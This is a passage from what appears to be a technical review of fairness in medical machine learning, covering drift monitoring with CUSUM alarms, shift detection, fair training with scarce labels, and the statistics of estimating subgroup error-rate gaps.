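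None of these methods gave a worthwhile gain over ordinary training on the same years. For sepsis, at a 10% risk threshold, the adversarial network had a true-positive rate of 0.75 and the ordinary network 0.76, both with a false-positive rate of 0.32. Tuning tended to select an invariance weight so small that it hardly affected training, and larger weights did not help either. Adding more recent data helped more, with ordinary networks trained on 2008–2016 beating those trained on 2008–2010 by up to 0.049 AUROC.

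This may be partly the same problem that marginal removal has when prevalence differs between groups. Long stays rose from 29.8% of patients in the first period to 35.2% in the last, so features that predict a long stay also carry information about the year, and hiding the year weakens them. The result is for accuracy across all patients. The networks received sex and race as inputs, but the main results do not compare groups, so they do not show whether hiding the year helps or harms any group. That comparison would have been informative because White patients fell from 75% to 61% of the cohort.

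Other studies each cover only half of the question. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* takes networks that learned general patterns from large collections of unlabelled health records and adapts them to clinical predictions, aiming for accuracy over time. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness-aware Domain Generalization in Changing Environments (2023)* describes a suitable experiment for general machine learning. The model learns from a sequence of past periods with known group membership, and the researchers then test its accuracy and fairness on unseen periods.

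Some datasets make it impossible to test how fairness gaps change over time. Lu and Xu trained their invariant features on diabetes records from 1999 to 2008, but split the patients by race, not by year. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, which used the same public records, the researchers planned a step to correct for changes over time but had to leave it out because the data do not include the year of each hospital stay.

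### Raising an alarm when a gap grows

Without a model that is sure to stay fair, a hospital has to watch the gap. The simplest alarm goes off when a single quarter's gap passes a limit, but a gap measured on a few dozen sick patients jumps about by chance. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time instead. Let S be the gap measured in period t, μ₀ its usual size and κ a small allowance for harmless variation. The running total is

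$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + S_t - \mu_0 - \kappa)$$

and the alarm goes off when C reaches a threshold h. Quarters with a small gap pull the total down, but never below zero.

The invented series below shows the gap in true-positive rate between women and men. The usual gap μ₀ is 0.05, κ is 0.02 and h is 0.10. The real gap doubles to 0.10 at the start of quarter 5.

| Quarter | Measured gap | Added to the total | Running total |
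|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.08 | +0.01 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.12 | +0.05 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.11 | +0.04 | 0.13 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off in quarter 8, the fourth quarter of the change. A rule that reacted to any single gap above 0.125 would have raised a false alarm in quarter 2, when the gap was high by chance, and missed the real change. Lowering h to 0.05 would move the real alarm up to quarter 7 but also cause a false one in quarter 2. Once the gap has doubled, the total grows by 0.03 a quarter on average, so it takes three to four quarters to reach a threshold of 0.10 and five to reach 0.15.

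In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) measured this trade-off on synthetic patients, where they knew when the gap had changed. They simulated 16 diseases, such as diabetes and sepsis, generated three cohorts for each, and trained ordinary boosted decision trees with no fairness term. In windows of 1,200 patients, they compared patients who had Medicaid or no insurance with patients who had commercial insurance, and defined the gap as the larger of the differences in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. From window 20, they gradually lowered the scores of sick patients in the disadvantaged group, a drastic change. They set the threshold at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the gap during eight baseline windows.

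| Threshold | Changes detected | Average delay, when detected | False alarms | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

At a hospital that sees 1,200 relevant patients a quarter, a delay of 2.5 windows is more than seven months. The average delay understates the drawback of the strict threshold because it excludes the changes that the threshold missed.

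The errors depended much more on the cohort than on the disease. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from cohorts generated with one random seed, and seven of the eight missed changes came from cohorts generated with another. Noisy baselines produced high thresholds, so the changes went undetected. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population does not carry over to another, and they do not recommend a default threshold.

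The short baseline explains much of this. With a standard deviation of about 0.05, the average of eight independent windows has a standard error of about 0.018, while the allowance κ was only 0.005. If the estimated usual gap is too low by one standard error, the total climbs by about 0.013 per window even when nothing has changed, and reaches 0.31, the average middle threshold, after about 24 windows. With a larger allowance, a hospital would detect small changes later or not at all.

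An alarm can also compare the gap with a fixed limit instead of the model's own past. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) set separate decision thresholds for each group to equalise positive rates, then simulated a drift that undid 60% of the resulting change in the gap. The alarm added up the amounts by which the parity gap exceeded 0.11 (a limit of 0.1 plus an allowance of 0.01) and went off when the total passed 0.1.

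Of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the alarm flagged nine within two steps of deployment, because the correction had never brought the gap below 0.1. It flagged another five at seven or eight steps into the drift and never flagged the other seven. The only health data came from a national survey of 15,830 people, with race as the protected attribute. On this survey, the correction reduced a logistic regression's parity gap from 0.069 to 0.013. Even after the simulated drift, the gap would have reached only about 0.05, so the simulation's design ruled out an alarm. For a random forest, the correction increased the gap from 0.089 to 0.253. Narla traced this to choosing the thresholds on the forest's own training records. When the thresholds were chosen on held-out records, the gap fell to 0.037.

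A fixed limit on the gap can catch a model that was unfair from the first day. An alarm based on the model's own history would miss it, because that history already includes the unfairness. Neither would have caught everything that happened to the veterans. An alarm for a growing gap doesn't go off when both groups get worse together, or when the gap narrows because the better-served group gets worse. Tracking each group's error rate as well as the gap would catch both cases.

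### Monitoring images and records without diagnoses

Measuring a gap in error rates requires confirmed outcomes, which arrive late. Davis and colleagues had to drop data from the last quarter of 2023 because they could not yet know those patients' 30-day outcomes. An image archive may never get confirmed diagnoses for most patients. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that calibration can drift before measures based on delayed outcomes reveal a problem. Inputs are available at once, which makes them appealing to monitor instead.

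Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested how well this works for eye screening in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They trained an ordinary network to grade diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs from California. The share of patients needing referral that the network identified ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. It was lowest for Native American patients, who had 261 test images. If disease was as common in this group as overall, about 37 of those images showed it, so the standard error of the 0.50 figure is about 0.08.

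Their best detector needs no diagnoses. The developer mixes images from the original validation set with images from current use and trains a second network to tell the two apart. If that network does better than chance on images not used to train it, the two sets differ. The detector's false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%.

The researchers simulated changes by limiting the "current" images to one kind of patient. After training on 500 images, the detector always identified a switch to patients with other eye conditions. Even with 30,000 training images, it identified a switch to all-female patients only 79% of the time. Switches to rarer ethnic groups were easier to detect than a switch to Latin American patients, who already made up 70% of the data.

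How easily a shift could be detected had little to do with how much harm it would cause. The disease network caught 66% of referable cases in both women and men, so a shift in patients' sex, the hardest to detect, would not have led it to miss more cases in either group. The easily detected shift to patients with other eye conditions would have raised the share of cases caught to 82%, from 58% among patients without those conditions, though false alarms would also have risen. Koch and colleagues say that a shift need not mean worse performance, and that an alert should start an investigation.

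The more serious failure is a gap that grows without triggering an alert. Suppose a model flags 20 of every 100 women and catches 8 of the 10 who are sick. A new guideline then counts another 10 women, with milder signs, as sick, and the model had flagged only 2 of them. Its true-positive rate for women drops from 80% to 50%. The images, scores and flags are unchanged, so no test on them can detect the drop. If the guideline doesn't change men's diagnoses and the model catches 80% of sick men, there is now a 30-point gap between men and women.

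The test can also miss changes in small groups, because they barely alter the overall data. Asiaee and Aryan showed that demographic parity can drift when prevalence changes within a group. Suppose women are 9% of patients and the share who are sick doubles from 10% to 20%. That changes fewer than one record in a hundred from healthy to sick, but if the model's true-positive rate is 50 points above its false-positive rate, its positive rate for women rises by 5 points. A hospital could test each group separately, but it would need enough recent patients in the smallest one.

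One of the simpler shift detectors that Koch and colleagues tried compares the distribution of the disease model's outputs on the two sets of images. If the model uses a representation with marginal invariance to sex, a change in the share of women among the patients doesn't change that distribution. The detector therefore cannot detect the change, even if the model makes more errors on women. A hospital that uses a fair representation would do better to run its shift detector on the original images.

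A partial remedy is to identify in advance where a model is weak. Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this with *DriftFair*, built for census data on home ownership and for COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. They use a decision tree to find the regions of the data where the model makes many errors, and mark those that depend on a sensitive attribute such as sex. They then measure what share of new cases falls in the marked regions, and retrain with extra synthetic examples if that share or the measured unfairness grows too much. Counting cases in a region needs no new labels, but the method assumes that the model's weak spots stay where they were. A new guideline like the one in the example above would break that assumption.

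Koch and colleagues summarise European law as requiring the manufacturer of a medical device to "plan, establish, document, implement, maintain and update a post-market surveillance system". The manufacturer must track the device's performance and safety throughout its life, take corrective action when necessary, and inform the authorities when it does. For the United States, they point to the Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will update a model. None of the duties they summarise concerns how well a device performs for subgroups of patients.

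## Training fair models with few labelled patients

A hospital that finds a growing fairness gap may want to retrain its model, which requires labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) puts the time to label one medical image at 2 to 15 minutes, so 1,000 labels take an expert 33 to 250 hours. Fair training also requires labels for patients in every group, including the smallest.

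### Why scarcity hurts the smallest group twice

The archive described earlier has 10,000 scans, including 700 from Black patients, of which 35 show the disease. The disease head has only those 35 scans to learn what the disease looks like in Black patients. Class-conditional removal then uses the same 35 to check whether sick Black and sick White patients have matching features. The average of a feature over 35 patients has a standard error of about 0.17 standard deviations. Even if the features match perfectly in the whole population, the sample will usually show a difference of about that size, and training will distort the extractor to remove it. A matching term computed on one training batch has even less data, since about four in five batches of 64 scans contain no sick Black patient.

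An adversary can also miss a disparity that affects a small group. Madras and colleagues show this with a representation made of a single yes-or-no feature. Group 0 makes up 95% of the patients and group 1 makes up 5%. The feature is "yes" for 40% of group 1 and 3% of group 0, so a classifier that flags every "yes" has a parity gap of 37 points. An adversary with the standard loss learns that a "yes" patient has about a 40% chance of belonging to group 1 and a "no" patient about a 3% chance. Both are below half, so it predicts group 0 for everyone and appears to have found no difference between the groups.

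Averaging the adversary's error within each group, as Madras and colleagues do, fixes this. But each patient in group 1 then counts 19 times as much as a patient in group 0, so a few unusual scans from group 1 can strongly affect what the extractor learns.

### Shrinking the labelled set on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of having few labels by training the same model on, for example, 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels and testing each version on the same patients. They should repeat each step with different random samples of the labelled patients, because a small sample may include two sick patients from a group or none. They should also plot each group's performance as well as the gap between groups.

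| Labelled patients | True-positive rate, large group | True-positive rate, small group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 78% | 55% | 23 points |
| 100 | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

The gap is smallest with 100 labels, when the model is nearly useless for both groups.

Medical studies rarely report how both performance and fairness change with the number of labels. *SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026) varied the fraction of labels in intensive care records but compared groups only with all the labels. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on between 3,000 and 66,000 chest X-rays but reported fairness only for those trained on all 66,000. The evidence on each remedy below is therefore mostly indirect.

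### Reusing a fair representation for a new disease

One remedy is to learn a fair representation where data are plentiful, freeze it, and train a small classifier on it for a disease with few labels. Madras and colleagues tested the reuse on insurance records from over 60,000 patients, with age over 70 as the protected attribute. The training had three parts:

1. An adversary tried to predict the age group from the features and from a label recording whether the patient had other serious illnesses.
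2. A decoder tried to rebuild the original record from the features, so that the extractor kept information useful for other tasks.
3. The researchers then froze the extractor and trained ordinary classifiers on its features for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient would have a claim for a certain kind of condition that year.

The table gives the gap in false-positive rate plus the gap in false-negative rate, averaged over the ten tasks.

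| Source of the features | Average sum of the two gaps |
|---|---|
| None; a network trained directly on the records | 0.26 |
| Ordinary network trained on the first label | 0.24 |
| Network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.23 |
| Adversary that received only predictions and labels | 0.25 |
| Adversary that received the features | 0.16 |

Removing age information from the features gave the fairest classifier on seven of the ten tasks, with only a small loss of accuracy. These averages imply a reduction of about 40% compared with the network trained directly on the records, although the paper's text gives about 20%. Making the first task's predictions fair did little for the next task, so another team cannot reuse a fairness correction made to one model's output.

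The experiment did not test training with few labels, because the new classifiers learned from a share of about 20,000 held-out patients. The gaps in error rates between age groups also still summed to 0.44 for one metabolic condition. Hiding age among patients with the same label on the original task does not guarantee equalized odds for another disease, whereas hiding age across all patients would have guaranteed demographic parity on every new task.

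Later work makes the idea more flexible. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) describes a representation from which a user can remove a chosen attribute, or a combination of attributes, after training. The tests used drawings of simple shapes and photographs of faces, so they do not settle whether the approach works in medicine.

The closest medical test, *Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development* (Tohyama, Han and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. It used 7,169 heart ultrasound examinations from one Boston hospital, each with a median of 41 videos. A foundation model turned each video into 512 numbers, and a small network combined these into a single set of 512 for the whole examination. The researchers trained this network on clinical tasks alongside two adversaries, models trained to predict the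 patient's sex and race. They then froze the network and trained simple classifiers for 21 tasks, such as detecting a leaking valve, on patients who were not in the network's training data.

Without the adversaries, the combined features raised AUROC by an average of 8.4 points over the foundation model's own features, but they also made sex and race easier to predict. With an adversary weight of 0.1, the gain was 9.0 points, and sex and race were about as easy to predict as before. Larger weights made sex somewhat harder to predict but lowered accuracy a lot, and no weight clearly made race harder to predict.

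AUROC differed between racial groups from the start, and training with weights of 0.1 or 0.2 did not significantly change those differences. At 0.5 and above, performance fell substantially in every group. The test could have missed a small benefit, and AUROC does not measure error rates at a fixed threshold. Some tasks had very few cases. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, was present in 1.8% of examinations, which suggests about 55 training cases, perhaps ten of them in Black patients.

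### Pretraining without labels

Self-supervised pretraining trains the feature extractor on the records themselves, without labels. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each record and trains the extractor to give the copies similar features and other records different ones. Masked autoencoding hides part of a record and trains the network to fill it in. The developer then trains a small head on the few labelled patients, either keeping the extractor frozen or continuing to train some of its layers.

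Training the feature extractor on unlabelled records might make a model fairer, because biased diagnoses cannot affect an extractor trained without them. But the unlabelled archive also contains few patients from the small groups, and learning to describe whole records does not require the extractor to discard sex or age.

Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, compared contrastive pretraining with ordinary training, neither of which included a fairness term. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data for 18,100 patients. To measure fairness, the researchers calculated the ratio between two groups for each of several error rates and positive rates, then averaged how far these ratios were from 1, so a lower score is fairer. Pretraining lowered the score from 0.24 to 0.21, while AUROC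 fell from 0.839 to 0.829.

Part of this improvement is levelling down. AUROC for Black patients was 0.762 with ordinary training and 0.759 with pretraining, so their shortfall relative to all patients shrank from 7.7 to 7.0 points only because the overall AUROC fell. The paper's largest reported gain in fairness, 30%, comes from a depression dataset on which both models performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.52.

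They also varied the number of labels, drawing between 10 and 150 patients from each ethnic group. With up to 20 patients per group, the two methods deviated from parity about equally. With 40 or more, the pretrained model's deviation shrank faster. If a tenth of patients died, 40 patients would include only four deaths. Drawing equal numbers from each group removes the imbalance that makes a real shortage of labels unfair. The published curve shows deviation from parity, but not whether predictions became more accurate for any group.

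The model was fairest, with the lowest deviation, when the researchers froze only the middle of the extractor's three layers. Freezing also reduces accuracy when labels are plentiful. In the pooled records of Ill and colleagues, average precision for kidney injury was 0.45 with a frozen, pretrained extractor, 0.63 after further training of the whole network, and 0.67 for boosted decision trees trained on labels alone. For death in hospital, however, the further-trained network outperformed the same network without pretraining at every label fraction.

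*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared medical imaging networks whose starting weights were trained on everyday photographs, with or without labels. Averaged over all patients, both kinds did better than networks with random starting weights when labelled medical images were scarce, and the two did not differ significantly.

There is a good argument for pretraining when a model moves to a new site. In *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) paired images of digits with images of objects, so that a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a plane. They then broke this link and trained a new head to recognise the objects from a small number of the new images. Features from ordinary training gave 51.5% accuracy, barely above chance, because the network had learned to use the easier digits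 instead of the objects. Features from contrastive pretraining gave 86%.

If a network has learned only the shortcut, a new head cannot recover the disease signs. Shi and colleagues found the same advantage for self-supervised features on pathology slides after linking the hospital to the label in the training data, but they did not compare groups of patients.

The evidence comparing patient groups at new hospitals suggests the opposite. CheXzero, which learned without disease labels, generally had larger gaps between groups than an ordinary network outside its home hospital. It had no small head trained on local labels, so this result doesn't show whether adding one would narrow the gaps.

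### Pseudo-labels favour the groups a model already serves well

In semi-supervised learning, a model trained on the few labelled patients predicts labels for the unlabelled ones, and training continues with these pseudo-labels as if they were true. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) explains why this can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Suppose the first model is right for 90% of men and 65% of women. Among 1,000 unlabelled patients of each sex, it produces 100 wrong pseudo-labels for men and 350 for women, and the model learns those errors in the next round of training.

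Their theory traces the problem to the first, labelled stage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a model trained on N_L labelled examples is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(4/\delta)}{N_L}} + P(Y^* \ne Y)$$

where the last term is the error that even the best possible classifier makes. With δ at 5%, the first term is 0.09 for 1,000 labelled patients and 0.50 for 35. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the bound for the smaller group allows a model no better than a coin toss, and that model would supply the group's pseudo-labels.

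Zhu and colleagues measure who gains with a benefit ratio, computed separately for each group:

$$\text{benefit ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy with pseudo-labels} - \text{accuracy with few labels}}{\text{accuracy with all labels} - \text{accuracy with few labels}}$$

If pseudo-labels raise men's accuracy from 80% to 88%, and full labels would raise it to 92%, men get 8 of the 12 points that full labels would add, a ratio of 0.67. If women's accuracy falls from 60% to 57%, and full labels would raise it to 80%, women lose 3 points where full labels would add 20, a ratio of −0.15. A fair method would give both groups the same ratio.

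Their experiments used ordinary images and text, and many of their "groups" were the classes the model had to recognise. With 25 labelled pictures for each of ten classes, accuracy on cars started high and kept rising, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When the researchers cut the labels for dogs and four other classes to 12 each, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

Developers usually keep only pseudo-labels in which the model is confident. This removes some errors, but it may also remove most of the small group's patients, because the model is less sure about them. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) balances the pseudo-labels to counter this when classifying faces as male or female. In the same paper, training on the true labels of a large face dataset reduced the accuracy gap between men and women on a second collection from 49 to 26 points. Further training on a mixture that included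 labelled images from the second collection reduced the gap to below 1 point.

Wrong pseudo-labels concentrated in one group are a form of label bias, like the mislabelled mammograms in Stanley and colleagues' study. In that study, choosing the threshold on clean labels prevented most of the harm to the majority group, so a hospital that trains on pseudo-labels should keep some true labels for choosing the threshold.

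### Synthetic images for rare groups and conditions

Another way to address the shortage of labelled patients is to generate synthetic images. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained diffusion models on labelled images, and on unlabelled ones where available. They generated equal numbers of images for each group, kept each disease as common as in the original data, and trained an ordinary classifier on the real and synthetic images together. Percentages in the table are relative changes unless given in percentage points.

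| Task | Labelled data | Result at home | Result outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph-node slides | 100 or 1,000 images from two of three hospitals in the scarcity tests | Accuracy gap between hospitals up to 20 points smaller | Accuracy 48.5% above a plain model, 3.2% above one trained with colour changes |
| Five findings on chest X-rays | 201,055 images | AUROC gap by race 31.7% smaller | AUROC 5.2% higher, gap by sex 44.6% smaller |
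| High-risk skin conditions | At most 100 cases from the rarer sex | Sensitivity 27.3% higher | Sensitivity 63.5% higher, gap by sex 7.5 times smaller |

Synthetic images helped most with 100 labels, and this is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies when labels are truly scarce. However, the outside results for slides used all the labels, and most of the gain there came from a much simpler method, randomly changing the colours of the images. Labels were not scarce in the chest X-ray test, and the outside archive did not record race.

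The skin results need the most caution. The outside images came from Australia, and the diffusion model had trained on unlabelled images from there, so the clinics were new to the classifier but not to the whole system. The sex that was rare in training was also the majority in the Australian data, which favours any method that improves results for that sex. Other image changes, such as random rotations and contrast shifts, raised accuracy but harmed fairness in this task. In contrast, *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing images in training made medical models fairer and demographic traits harder to detect.

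In an earlier version of the study (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023), adding synthetic images slightly lowered performance on data from the same source as the training data when there were up to 1,000 cases from the rarer sex. Dermatologists also judged only half of the synthetic skin images good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis of those images matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as for real images (54%). The training data held fewer than 50 melanomas, so every synthetic melanoma is a variation on those few. Ktena and colleagues warn that a poor generator can make bias worse and that synthetic images do not replace collecting real ones.

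Moroianu and colleagues generated synthetic chest X-rays from each radiology report in the MIMIC-CXR training set, covering every combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. This gave 565,154 images after quality checks. They pretrained a classifier on these images and then trained it further on real ones. With fewer than 10,000 real images, it matched or beat an ordinary classifier trained on all 66,000.

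The table compares the two classifiers with all 66,000 real images. Each gap is the difference between the best- and worst-served of eight groups defined by sex and age.

| Archive | AUROC gap, real images only | AUROC gap, synthetic first | Underdiagnosis gap, real images only | Underdiagnosis gap, synthetic first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (home) | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| CheXpert | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
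| NIH | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| PadChest | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

At PadChest, all eight groups improved, but the AUROC gap grew because the best-served group gained more. This is the opposite of levelling down, but a reader who looked only at the gap would count it as a failure.

The design partly achieves what fair representation learning aims for. Every report appears with both sexes and all four racial groups, so the findings are about equally common in each, and the network gains little by using sex or race as a shortcut. Age stayed within five years of the real patient's age, so it is still linked with disease. The underdiagnosis gaps across age and sex remain very large.

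The generator also had few real images to learn from for some groups. The real training set contained 2,452 X-rays from Asian patients, from which the generator made 97,903 synthetic ones. The quality check accepted an image only if existing classifiers recognised the intended race, sex and age. It rejected more than a third of the requested Asian images, mostly because the classifiers did not recognise the intended race. The images that passed may exaggerate the features those classifiers associate with each group. On the home archive, Asian women were the only one of the eight sex and race groups whose AUROC did not improve significantly.

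In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add to an image generator feedback from doctors on which images show a disease correctly and a penalty for favouring common groups. They report fairness gains, averaged over several measures, of 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain scans, with competitive accuracy. They also gave some patients extra weight when training the classifier, so the generated images may not account for all of the gain.

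In a blinded comparison, experts chose the synthetic image over a real one as the better example of the disease in 85% of skin pairs, 55% of chest X-ray pairs and 25% of brain-scan pairs. The synthetic brain scans were evidently less convincing, which fits the smaller gain. Li and colleagues report that the patterns also held in three outside collections. One of these, IXI, consists of scans from healthy volunteers, so it cannot show whether a dementia model misses more cases in one group.

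*Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* describes a model that generates synthetic intensive care records, with realistic patterns of missing measurements, for patients with chosen characteristics. The model made the synthetic cohorts fairer and improved classifiers for under-represented groups in some settings.

### When demographic labels are missing

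All of these remedies except pretraining and plain pseudo-labelling require data on each patient's group at some point. Where the record is incomplete, a developer can treat "unknown" as a separate group, as Tohyama and colleagues did for the 417 examinations without a recorded sex and the 498 without a recorded race. The adversary then also learns to detect whether the group was recorded, and the extractor uses some of its capacity to hide that.

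Another option is to predict the missing attribute from the image. Sex is easy to predict from chest X-rays, but a race classifier may fail in another country, and its errors would give the adversary wrong labels to train on. The hospital would also be creating sensitive data that patients never gave it.

Creager describes a method that needs no demographic labels. It relies on the tendency of ordinary training to learn shortcuts:

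1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Search for a split of the training data into two parts on which that model's errors follow different patterns.
3. Treat the two parts as if they were known groups, and train a second model to work equally well on both.

Suppose an ordinary model detects a collapsed lung by finding chest drains. The search would tend to put images that fit this shortcut in one part of the data and images that contradict it in the other, so a model that has to work on both parts cannot rely on drains.

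Creager's tests did not use medical data. In one benchmark, the inferred groups gave a worst-group accuracy close to that of a method with access to the true groups. They also improved worst-group accuracy in a test on toxic online comments. In a third test, on coloured digits, the method worked well when colour predicted the label better than shape did. When shape was the better predictor, ordinary training already did well and the inferred groups made results worse, because the first model's mistakes no longer revealed the shortcut.

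That limit matters for chest X-rays, where ordinary models seem to depend only slightly on sex. A split based on such a model's errors might separate blurred images from sharp ones, or mild disease from severe, and leave the gap between women and men unchanged.

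## Measuring fairness gaps with few labelled patients

A shortage of diagnoses makes fairness hard to measure as well as hard to achieve. The precision of a true-positive rate depends on how many sick patients each group has in the test set. If the true rate is p and a group has n sick patients, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A true-positive rate of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.13 when estimated from nine sick patients and 0.04 when estimated from one hundred. The gap between two groups' rates combines the errors in both, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large when the groups are the same size.

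The same arithmetic tells a researcher how many sick patients to collect. To detect a real gap of size d, each group needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting the gap. For a gap of 5 points this comes to about 1,000 sick patients per group. If 5% of patients have the disease, each group needs 20,000 patients.

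| Sick patients per group | Patients per group at 5% prevalence | Standard error of one group's rate | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 180 | 13 points | 19 points | about 53 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4 points | 6 points | 16 points |
| 400 | 8,000 | 2 points | 3 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points | 5 points |

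Comparing two models on the same patients takes fewer cases, because only patients the models classify differently affect the result. Suppose that among 100 sick women a fair model finds eight whom the ordinary model misses, and misses two whom the ordinary model finds. The fair model's true-positive rate is 6 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 3. But if the models were equally good, ten such patients would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time.

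Clinical datasets often fall short of these numbers. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares the performance of two ordinary models, a random forest and a logistic regression, within clinical subgroups. Only 57 of the 156 subgroups had enough patients for adequate power, and the largest estimated difference was very uncertain. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives a kidney injury example in which a standard program recommends at least 511 patients for developing the model. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

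A test with too few patients can also make a model look fair. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic cohorts, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points but was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The researchers calculated that the smallest age group had too few sick patients for the test to detect a gap below 33 points. They treat this calculation as a guide to interpreting non-significant results, not as a strict limit. Gaps by neighbourhood deprivation were significant for all 16 diseases, even though they were smaller than the calculated minimum.

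When a group is very small, even the most extreme result cannot be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) works out this limit for different group sizes. Suppose a model refers 20% of all patients for follow-up but none of the 13 patients in one group. A model that referred patients in every group at the same 20% rate would still refer none of the 13 about 5.5% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold.

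### Why the largest gap is usually an overestimate

Many papers measure the fairness gap as the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. Chance raises some measured rates and lowers others, so the difference between the extremes is too large on average. With 50 sick patients per group and a true-positive rate that is really 0.80 in every group, the measured gap averages about 6 percentage points for two groups, 13 for five and 16 for eight. A model can therefore look less fair by age than by sex only because the researchers divided age into more groups.

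Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that six common summaries of group differences all have this upward bias. For the variance between groups, the bias has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \text{average of the groups' squared standard errors}$$

A researcher can estimate the last term and subtract it. No such simple formula exists for the largest gap.

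Bootstrapping, the usual method for calculating an interval, adds a second chance error to the measure. It recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the test patients, and the resampled rates vary around observed rates that already contain chance error. In simulations with 100 groups of 50 people and equal accuracy in every group, the 95% bootstrap interval for the uncorrected variance never contained the true value of zero. Subtracting both errors brought the intervals' coverage close to the intended 95%.

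Lum and colleagues then applied the correction to an ordinary model that predicts income from census data. The uncorrected intervals implied that the true-positive rate differed between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out equal rates.

A permutation test is a practical alternative for the largest gap. The auditor shuffles the group labels among patients with the same diagnosis, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. If shuffled labels often produce a gap as large as the real one, chance could explain the real gap. Roy and colleagues used this kind of test.

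### Adversarial training with nine diabetic patients in a group

In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested fair representation learning on a public dataset of 768 women of Pima heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes. Their network had a gradient reversal layer and an adversary that predicted the patient's age group. They compared it with a logistic regression on 154 test patients. The table gives recall, also called the true-positive rate.

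| Age group | Diabetic patients in the test set | Found by logistic regression | Found by the adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 (63%) | 9 (56%) |
| 30 to 50 | 29 | 19 (66%) | 19 (66%) |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 (56%) | 7 (78%) |
| Largest gap | | 10 points | 22 points |

Adversarial training raised measured recall in the oldest group and more than doubled the gap between age groups, but the whole change comes from finding two more patients in one group and one fewer in another. Each diabetic patient over 50 changes that group's recall by 11 points. If true recall were 63% in every age group, a test set like this one would still show a largest gap of about 21 points on average, so the adversarial network's 22-point gap is about what chance alone would produce.

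The researchers repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data. The average gap fell from 0.33 to 0.30 with adversarial training, with a standard deviation above 0.27 for both models. Most of that variation comes from differences between the splits, so it is better to compare the models within each split. The gap shrank in three splits, grew in one and stayed the same in one. If adversarial training had no effect, there would still be a 31% chance of the gap shrinking in at least three of the four splits where it changed. All five splits also reuse the same 81 women over 50, so more splits would add little information about older women in general.

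Yata and colleagues acknowledge two further flaws in the design. They chose the adversary's weight using recall on the test set, which tends to inflate the reported results. They also compared a network with a logistic regression, so any difference could come from the network rather than the adversary.

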